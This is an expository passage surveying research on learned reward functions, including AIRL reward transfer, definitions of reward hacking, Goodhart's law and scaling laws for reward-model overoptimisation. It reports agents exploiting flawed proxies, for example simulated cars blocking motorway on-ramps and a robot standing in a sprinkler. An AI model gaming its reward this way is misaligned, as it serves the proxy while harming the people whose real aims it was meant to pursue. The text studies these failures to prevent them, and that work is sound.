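They present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly, which they could have done by adding clips of poor running to the 8-million-step data. In a ten-by-ten grid, by contrast, training the first agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new agents. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward did start to grow after 400,000 steps, so the reward became less accurate without producing noticeably worse behaviour.

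A new agent can fail for two reasons, and its return under the learned reward helps to tell them apart. The failing Atari agents collected increasing learned reward as their scores fell, so the reward favoured bad play. If the coverage hypothesis is right, some HalfCheetah rewards may still rank good running highest but give an untrained agent no useful signal for improving. An agent with that problem would earn less than the first agent under both the learned and the true reward. Starting that agent from demonstrations might help, but an agent that exploits a loophole needs a different reward.

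### One network or five

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, "inside" and "outside", separated by a wall with a narrow doorway. The true reward favours staying inside. The first agents mostly did so, so few comparisons showed the outside. McKinney and colleagues calculated the new agents' policies directly from the frozen reward instead of training them, so a failure could not be due to poor training.

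Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent from the same run. The first agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would not have shown that the number of networks mattered.

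Averaging helps because a network's output for a place missing from its training data depends partly on chance. Suppose all five networks give 10 to the best square inside the room, but give 15, 0, 3, −4 and 1 to a square outside. An agent trained on the first network leaves the room to reach that square. The average for the square is 3, so an agent trained on the average stays inside.

Averaging reward networks works only if the networks make different mistakes. Five networks trained on the same feeding runs could easily all learn to reward moving the spoon past the mouth, and their average would then reward it too.

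McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks and true rewards were simple, and that the failures on Atari may have other causes. They don't know whether using ensembles or training the first agent less would help on larger tasks. The new HalfCheetah agents used the same algorithm and settings as the first ones, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger learner would do with these rewards. A later section describes how relearning is used to check rewards that a designer has repaired.

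### Changing the dynamics after freezing the reward

A faulty reward can pass the relearning test every time, as the wrong learned column would for as long as the dishwasher stayed open.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, AIRL, to learn rewards that still work after the dynamics change. It learns from demonstrations by repeating four steps:

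1. Let the agent act, and record its moves.
2. Train a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the agent's.
3. Turn the classifier's output into a reward that is higher for moves that look like the expert's.
4. Update the agent on this reward.

The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s).

Here π(a | s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s, and g and h are neural networks. The reward in step 3 is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π(a | s). Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier cannot tell them apart, so D is one half. Then f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, so on its own it describes the expert's behavior.

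Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the kitchen and 0 for every step in the hall or the garden. Both the hall and the garden have a door to the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, being in the kitchen has a value of 10, and being in the hall or the garden has a value of 9. For an expert who always takes the best route, h converges to these values and g converges to the rewards. Going from the hall to the kitchen then gives f = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, as does every other move the expert would make, while going from the hall to the garden gives f = 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9.

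If the door between the hall and the kitchen is then locked, a robot whose network has attached these scores to the actions earns 0 for every push at the door. The detour through the garden earns −0.9 and nothing afterwards, so the robot stays at the door. A robot trained on g alone gets 1 per step in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, so it goes through the garden. AIRL therefore keeps g as the reward and discards h.

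### When a state-only reward transfers

Fu and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward plus a constant, and so works under any dynamics. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and all the environment's states must be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

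A chessboard example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a piece has to move to a neighbouring square every turn, so it alternates between black and white. Suppose we also add 0.9 to the reward on every black square and subtract 1 on every white one. With γ = 0.9, each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows it, so the best policy stays the same. If the rules later allow the piece to stand still, it can stay on a black square and collect the 0.9 bonus every turn. Letting it stand still during the demonstrations would have exposed the false bonus.

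The first condition excludes any reward that depends on actions, such as a penalty for effort. On HalfCheetah with unchanged dynamics, AIRL agents scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on the action and 892 when it could not.

In one transfer test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot that ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new agent. The table gives averages over five runs.

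| Source of the disabled robot's behaviour | True return |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy copied from the intact robot | −58.8 |

The new agent turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, although the demonstrator had run sideways. The learned reward had therefore captured something more general than the demonstrator's movements, but agents trained on it earned only 41% of the return that they earned with the true reward. In another test, the researchers moved the opening in a maze from one side to the other. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on actions led agents back to the old, now blocked path.

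Later results were often worse. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, agents trained on a state-only adversarial reward did badly even with the wall in its original position. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite other studies that found poor transfer and attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with AIRL. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, for training the new agent.

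Zhang and colleagues replace Fu and colleagues' second condition with one on the matrix P of the expert's probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, must be one less than the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. But the chessboard can meet it too, and the false bonus goes undetected there, so the condition can't be sufficient. Their basic random model also lets every state lead to every other, whereas a robot can only move to nearby positions. Their advice about algorithms may still be sound, since a poorly trained agent can fail even with a perfect reward.

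Such guarantees usually assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition for two experts under different dynamics no longer guarantees transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. This makes the choice of environments for those demonstrations, which Villin and colleagues studied, even more important.

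### Wind, gravity and random actions

Two recent papers test transfer in LunarLander, a game in which a small spacecraft has to land safely. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces PIRO, which learns a reward from demonstrations and penalises large changes to the reward in any one update. In theory, each updated reward then explains the demonstrations at least as well as the previous one. The proof assumes that the agent is perfectly trained at every step and that the penalty weight is very large, about 111,000 in the simple balancing task CartPole. The practical version keeps the CartPole weight between 0.001 and 10 and does not have this guarantee.

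On a seven-by-seven grid with a state-only true reward, PIRO's learned reward closely matched the true one, and its agent had a return of −8.48, compared with −9.24 for the expert. The researchers also learned a reward in LunarLander without wind, then used it to train an agent in random wind. They describe the resulting policy as "robust in general, despite some failure cases", and illustrate it with pictures of landings. They give no success rate and no result for an agent trained on the true reward in the same wind, so this is weak evidence that the learned reward transfers.

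Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested more changes. MAVRL learns a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It has a formula for how likely each piece of feedback would be under a given reward, and it looks for a reward that makes all the feedback likely. For stops, the probability that a person intervenes at a given step is

1 − exp(−λ × recent mistakes),

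where each mistake counts by how much return it costs, and older mistakes count for less. With λ = 1, mistakes that add up to 0.5 give a 39% chance of a stop, and mistakes that add up to 2 give 86%.

A program simulated all the feedback. The researchers froze each reward and trained new agents under increasingly altered dynamics. In the grids, they replaced the chosen action with a random one up to 80% of the time. In Acrobot, a double pendulum, they made the two links unequal. In LunarLander, they raised gravity from 10 to 12 and wind power from 0 to 25. The table gives average scores over ten runs before any of these changes, with the same total amount of feedback for every method. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour, and 100 to a nearly optimal agent trained on the true reward.

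| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 | 62 |
| Grid with traps | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 112 |

Combining the four types gave no clear advantage over the best single type at this stage. Baur and colleagues report that once the dynamics changed, performance fell more slowly with the combination than with one type. A policy that copied the expert deteriorated severely in LunarLander.

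Their graphs don't show how much of each drop comes from errors in the reward. When 80% of actions in the grids are random, all five actions become equally likely whatever the agent chooses, so every method ends at zero. Stronger wind makes landing harder even for an agent with the true reward. To separate this effect from errors in the reward, the researchers would need to train an agent on the true reward in the same wind, as Fu and colleagues did for the disabled robot.

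When several types of feedback are combined, one bad source can also lower the score sharply. In a separate test on the cliff grid, the simulated demonstrator acted much more randomly than MAVRL assumed. The score fell from 100 to 38, although the other three types of feedback still matched their formulas.

If an agent trained on the learned reward lands well in strong wind, the reward can't just be a record of the expert's control movements, because those movements no longer work. But wind doesn't change where the craft should land, so this test can't show whether the reward ranks the other landing places correctly. Checking that would need a test in which the best place is unavailable, and someone who knows which place is next best.

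## Why optimising a learned reward widens the gap

The accuracy of a reward network depends on the behaviour it has to score, and optimisation changes that behaviour. A small example with made-up numbers shows how a fairly accurate reward can become a harmful one. A language model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability before training | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
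| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives its highest score to C, the worst answer. But the model rarely gives C, so a test would hardly reveal the mistake. If a tester draws pairs of different answers from the model, the proxy ranks 92% of the pairs correctly, and its correlation with the true value is 0.88.

Suppose a developer trains the model on the proxy with the usual KL penalty of weight λ. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(proxy/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting and notes that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. A smaller λ weakens the penalty and so leads to more optimisation.

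| λ | A | B | C | Average proxy | Average true value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | −0.19 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.401 | −1.00 |

Early training mostly replaces B with A, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the remaining choice is between A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The average true value peaks at 0.862 when λ is about 0.035. As λ falls from 0.03 to 0.002, the average proxy value rises by only 0.02 while the average true value falls by 0.46.

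The last column explains the turning point. Differentiating the average true value gives

change in average true value per unit of 1/λ = covariance of true value and proxy under the current policy.

The covariance has the same sign as the correlation, so further optimisation helps only while the correlation under the current policy is positive. A developer who checked the proxy before training would know only the 0.88 in the first row.

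The proxy does harm because it scores A, the best answer, 0.28 too low and C 0.24 too high. The size of the errors doesn't explain the result, since the largest error is on A.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The proxy and the true value in the example are hackable because always answering C scores higher than always answering A under the proxy but lower under the true value. The definition covers every pair of policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other.

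Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only decision is which rooms to clean, because this proxy never scores cleaning one room above cleaning two.

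This changes once the robot can act with some randomness. Under the second proxy, a robot that cleans only the attic earns the same reward as one that cleans the attic and the kitchen. Suppose the second robot skips the attic one day in ten. Its average proxy reward falls to 0.9, below the first robot's 1, but its average true reward is 1.9.

A small change in probabilities can break almost any tie in this way, which is the intuition behind the paper's main theorem. If the true reward distinguishes between policies, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't remove this limit, because both sets still leave room for small changes in probabilities.

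If the robot has only a finite list of policies, such small changes are impossible, and useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Suppose robots differ only in how often they clean the attic. A proxy must then reward more cleaning and rank the robots correctly, reward less cleaning and rank them backwards, or give them all the same reward.

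*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators with the wrong dynamics. If a simulator ranks a large enough set of policies differently from how they rank in reality, it will put some pair in the opposite order, unless all the policies are tied in the simulator or in reality. An agent trained in a simulator can therefore go wrong even with the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than as specifications to optimise. They add that the strictness of their definition weakens this conclusion.

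Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too strict, because a real proxy will hardly ever rank every policy correctly. They also want a definition that excludes rewards nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Optimising that reward gives terrible results, but it would be odd to call it hacking. Finally, they want a definition to set a threshold below which mediocre behaviour counts as a failure.

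Proxy rewards and reward hacking can both be defined relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is a natural threshold because the designer could have used the base policy instead.

Under the first definition, the proxy in the three-answer example is hackable from the outset. Under the second, reward hacking means that the average true value falls below 0.743, its level before training. At λ = 0.01 the true value has passed its peak but is still above that level, at 0.784, so this is overoptimisation without reward hacking. Reward hacking begins when λ falls below about 0.008.

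Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five environments, and in all five the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the true return, which for trained policies is the median of five runs.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
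| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Blood glucose | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model in place of a large one | 16.4 | 9.2 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the motorway moved faster, even though the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's behaviour gave no sign of the problem. Earlier researchers had used the first three environments as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known cases, but not how common such cases are.

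### What a correlation guarantees

How much true reward could an agent lose if the designer knows only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case. The change in the average true reward is at least

σ · [r · z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)].

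Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and z is the rise in the average proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. It equals the average, under the new policy, of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1.

The first term grows with the proxy. The second grows as behaviour moves away from the base policy, and it grows fastest when rare behaviour becomes common. In the three-answer example at λ = 0.03, the first term contributes +0.134 and the second −0.016, so the true value must rise by at least 0.118. At λ = 0.002, C is about 50 times as common as before training, and the terms are +0.172 and −0.514, so the true value can fall by as much as 0.342. These limits equal the changes in the earlier table, so the example's true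 values are the worst that its correlation allows.

For behaviour that the base policy never produces, there is no guarantee at all.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this happens to reinforcement learning agents.

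An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Since returns are weighted sums of occupancies, each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the return measures how far a point lies in that direction. The angle between two rewards' directions is a STARC distance.

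For a single choice between three places, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the places have true rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1. The angle between the two rewards is about 70 degrees. An agent that starts by choosing evenly has an average true reward of 0.37. If it follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, its path has two parts:

1. It goes to the second place less often and to the other two more often. The true reward rises to 0.47, and the agent now chooses the first place 47% of the time and the third place 53%.
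2. It has stopped going to the second place altogether, so it has reached an edge of the triangle. It can now raise the proxy only by moving along the edge, from the first place towards the third. The true reward falls to zero.

In general, if the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the polytope, the true reward must rise until the path reaches a face. The path then has to turn, and the true reward may start to fall after each turn. The proxy also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, because the path is at a wider angle to the proxy's direction. In the example, the path along the edge is at 85 degrees to that direction.

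Small errors in the reward therefore tend to matter late in training. If the true reward's direction is within 10 degrees of the proxy's, the true reward can't fall until the path is more than 80 degrees from the proxy's direction. The next section describes a stopping rule based on this.

The angle between the true values and the proxy gives common and rare behaviour the same weight, whereas a correlation under the base policy gives common behaviour more. In the three-answer example, the correlation before training is 0.88, but the angle is exactly 90 degrees because C counts as much as A or B.

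To measure how often the drop occurs, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, grids with cliffs, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random rewards, used the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the second. They then calculated policies for each proxy at many levels of optimisation, which gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

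Poor training can't have caused these drops, because the researchers calculated the policies with a planning algorithm that was given the dynamics. But the figure counts every drop, however small, and depends on how they generated the rewards. A reward network's mistakes aren't random blends, so the figure doesn't predict how often a trained network would cause a drop. Drops were less severe for agents that gave most weight to immediate rewards.

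### Errors that cause no drop

A proxy can be wrong everywhere and still be safe to optimise. The simplest case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If the proxy were 0.28 too low for all three answers in the earlier example, A would still score highest, so training would still lead to A. In longer tasks, a constant added at every step is harmless only if the agent can't change how long a run lasts.

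When the agent makes a single choice and the proxy ranks every answer correctly, the proxy's covariance with the true value can't be negative under any policy. Optimising the proxy with a KL penalty therefore never lowers the average true value, even if the gaps between the scores are wrong.

If the proxy ranks outputs in the wrong order, the effect of optimising it depends on which outputs it misjudges. Wahi calculates the effect for a model with five possible outputs and an average true value of 0.31 before training. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true value rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 by λ = 0.05. The true value falls from the start when the proxy instead overrates a worthless output that the model already gives half the time.

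Before training, the first proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.93 and the second's is −0.43, so the second would not be a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

The effect of reward errors also depends on the amount of training. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs have almost no effect on the policy over a limited amount of training. But the probability below which an output counts as sufficiently rare shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the three-answer example, too, the high score for C made little difference at first.

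An error in the reward can also slow training without changing which output scores highest. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as one to start its answer with a verb. Only answers that followed both counted as correct. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one when answers that followed just one earned half the reward. It could learn both when those answers earned nothing. If it followed the two about equally often at the start, both reward schemes tended to work well.

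### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors in the examples so far are limited in size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers proxies with a few enormous errors. It defines the proxy as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normally distributed error.

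A KL penalty may not help against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. One answer in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. A policy that gives those answers once in 100,000 times also raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

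When errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL penalty by relying on ever rarer and larger errors. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so its average true value hardly changes. This doesn't work with light-tailed errors. If the probability of an error above x were e⁻ˣ, raising the average proxy reward by 10 through errors above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

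Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. A proxy with an upper limit on its value can't cause the problem, but the limit can introduce its own error when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to avoid losses beyond the limit.

They also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

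Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

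Yet optimising against reward models does cause overoptimisation in language models, as the next section describes. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors aren't independent of the true value. They give an example in which true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers worth more than 1 or less than −1, and for the rest it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting answers with ever higher scores never raises the average true value above 1.

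In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied two kinds of dependence between the true value and the proxy's error. In the first, both are normally distributed, and the true value varies more than the error. The true value then keeps rising with the proxy, whether or not the true value and the error are correlated, but the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring outputs shrinks towards zero.

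Suppose a proxy reward is the true value plus an independent error, with variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively. True value then rises by about 0.8 points on average for each extra point of proxy reward, even though the correlation between the two is only about 0.2 among outputs with a proxy reward above 10. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. Further optimisation can therefore still be useful when the correlation falls but stays positive.

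In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is lowest. The true value averages 1 before optimisation. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², outputs that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail, where the probability is 1/x³, the average is lower still, at about 0.000001. Large errors in this model occur almost only when the true value is close to zero, and with a lighter tail it has to be even closer.

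## Deciding how far to optimise

In the three-answer example, training helped until the penalty weight λ fell to about 0.035, and did harm after that. A designer can't find such a turning point by watching the proxy, because the proxy rises throughout. Researchers have looked for the turning point in experiments where the gold reward is known, and have also looked for stopping rules and penalties that work when it isn't.

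### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that began this line of research in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Using human labels would have cost too much, because fitting the curves took many measurements.

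They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, but it still moves the distribution of answers. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the model's answers becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 16 answers therefore costs 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 costs 5.9, and the best of 60,000 costs 10.0.

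Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The rise in gold reward followed one of two curves:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The constant α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the peak is at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 25 nats. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so a developer with a good enough proxy will run out of computing power before overoptimising with best-of-n.

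Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Network size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size, so a larger proxy mainly helped by making training go wrong later and less severely.

Training proxies on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training on the same set four times didn't.

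The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both.

A KL limit found with one optimisation method doesn't apply to another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same rise in gold reward, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward. The two methods looked much more similar when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

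"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports training runs done mostly without a KL penalty. Adding one had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because that score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

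The curve for reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate how much fresh feedback would help. Suppose a developer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each. Each stage covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)), so the total gain is the original curve plus β · d · ln k. This estimate, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, assumes that every new proxy has the same α and β and that the distances add up.

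Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward network, as it does in direct alignment algorithms, which fit a language model directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

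### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p, so p describes how much the comparisons for one prompt help with another. If the designer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gold reward can rise by at most

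σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

**The KL budget.** When a distribution moves by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of eᶠ. Let f be t times an answer's reward above the mean, for any positive t. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

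The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Nothing in this argument depends on the proxy, so even a perfect reward can't beat the limit. Best-of-n with perfect scores comes close to it:

| Answers per prompt | KL (nats) | Limit on the gain | Average gain with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
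| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons provide no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected amount by which the best of the 2pM relevant answers beats the mean reward. Replacing K with ln(1 + 2pM) in the earlier calculation shows that this amount is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

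If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.90σ and a million limit it to 4.45σ, so ten times the data raises the limit by 14%. The two terms are equal at 7.6 nats with 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats with a million, which in best-of-n is about 5,400 and 54,000 answers per prompt. Optimising beyond these points can't raise the limit.

Nobody knows p for a real dataset, but the designer can still use the formula to decide how much further to optimise as the dataset grows. Once 2pM is large, ten times as many comparisons justify another 2.3 nats of optimisation, whatever p is. For best-of-n, that means sampling ten times as many answers per prompt.

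These are limits, and a real system may fall well short of them. To show that the formula has the right shape, Aouad and colleagues select √(2M) answers, compare every pair and choose the best relevant one. As M grows with p fixed, this method achieves at least 71% of the limit. But with 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, it covers 447 answers, of which four or five are relevant to a prompt. The best of these is on average about 1σ above the mean, far below the limit of 3.90σ.

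The formula doesn't predict a fall in gold reward either. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy too far brings no further gain but does no harm. A trained network can overrate some answers, so gold reward may start to fall before optimisation reaches the budget in the formula.

### Testing the data formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number of prompts while keeping 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

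They then fitted this peak with four formulas, each with two free constants. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three sizes, the √(ln M) formula explained 97% to 99% when the labels always matched the gold scores. It explained 95% to 96% when the researchers trained the two smaller proxies on labels a third of which had been changed at random. Results were similar when they reweighted the stored answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

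The evidence is therefore strong for diminishing returns but weaker for the square root. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when that proxy's labels contained mistakes. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range of the data. For the larger proxies with perfect labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better.

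The experiment also tests only the shape of the curve, since the fitted constants absorb both σ and p. Every test answer was new to the proxies. If rewards were independent, comparisons of other answers would not have helped the proxies score these, so the proxies must have relied on similarities between answers that the theory leaves out. The researchers didn't train a language model on the proxies, which would have allowed more optimisation than choosing among 8,192 answers.

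### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The formula for data depends on an average over many prompts. Karwowski and colleagues offer a guarantee for a single training run, if the designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their polytope picture, the proxy rises more slowly after each turn in the path, and the rule is to stop as soon as

(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved by the occupancy measure) < sin θ · (size of the proxy reward),

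where the size ignores any part of the reward that can't affect which policy is better. Until then, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen.

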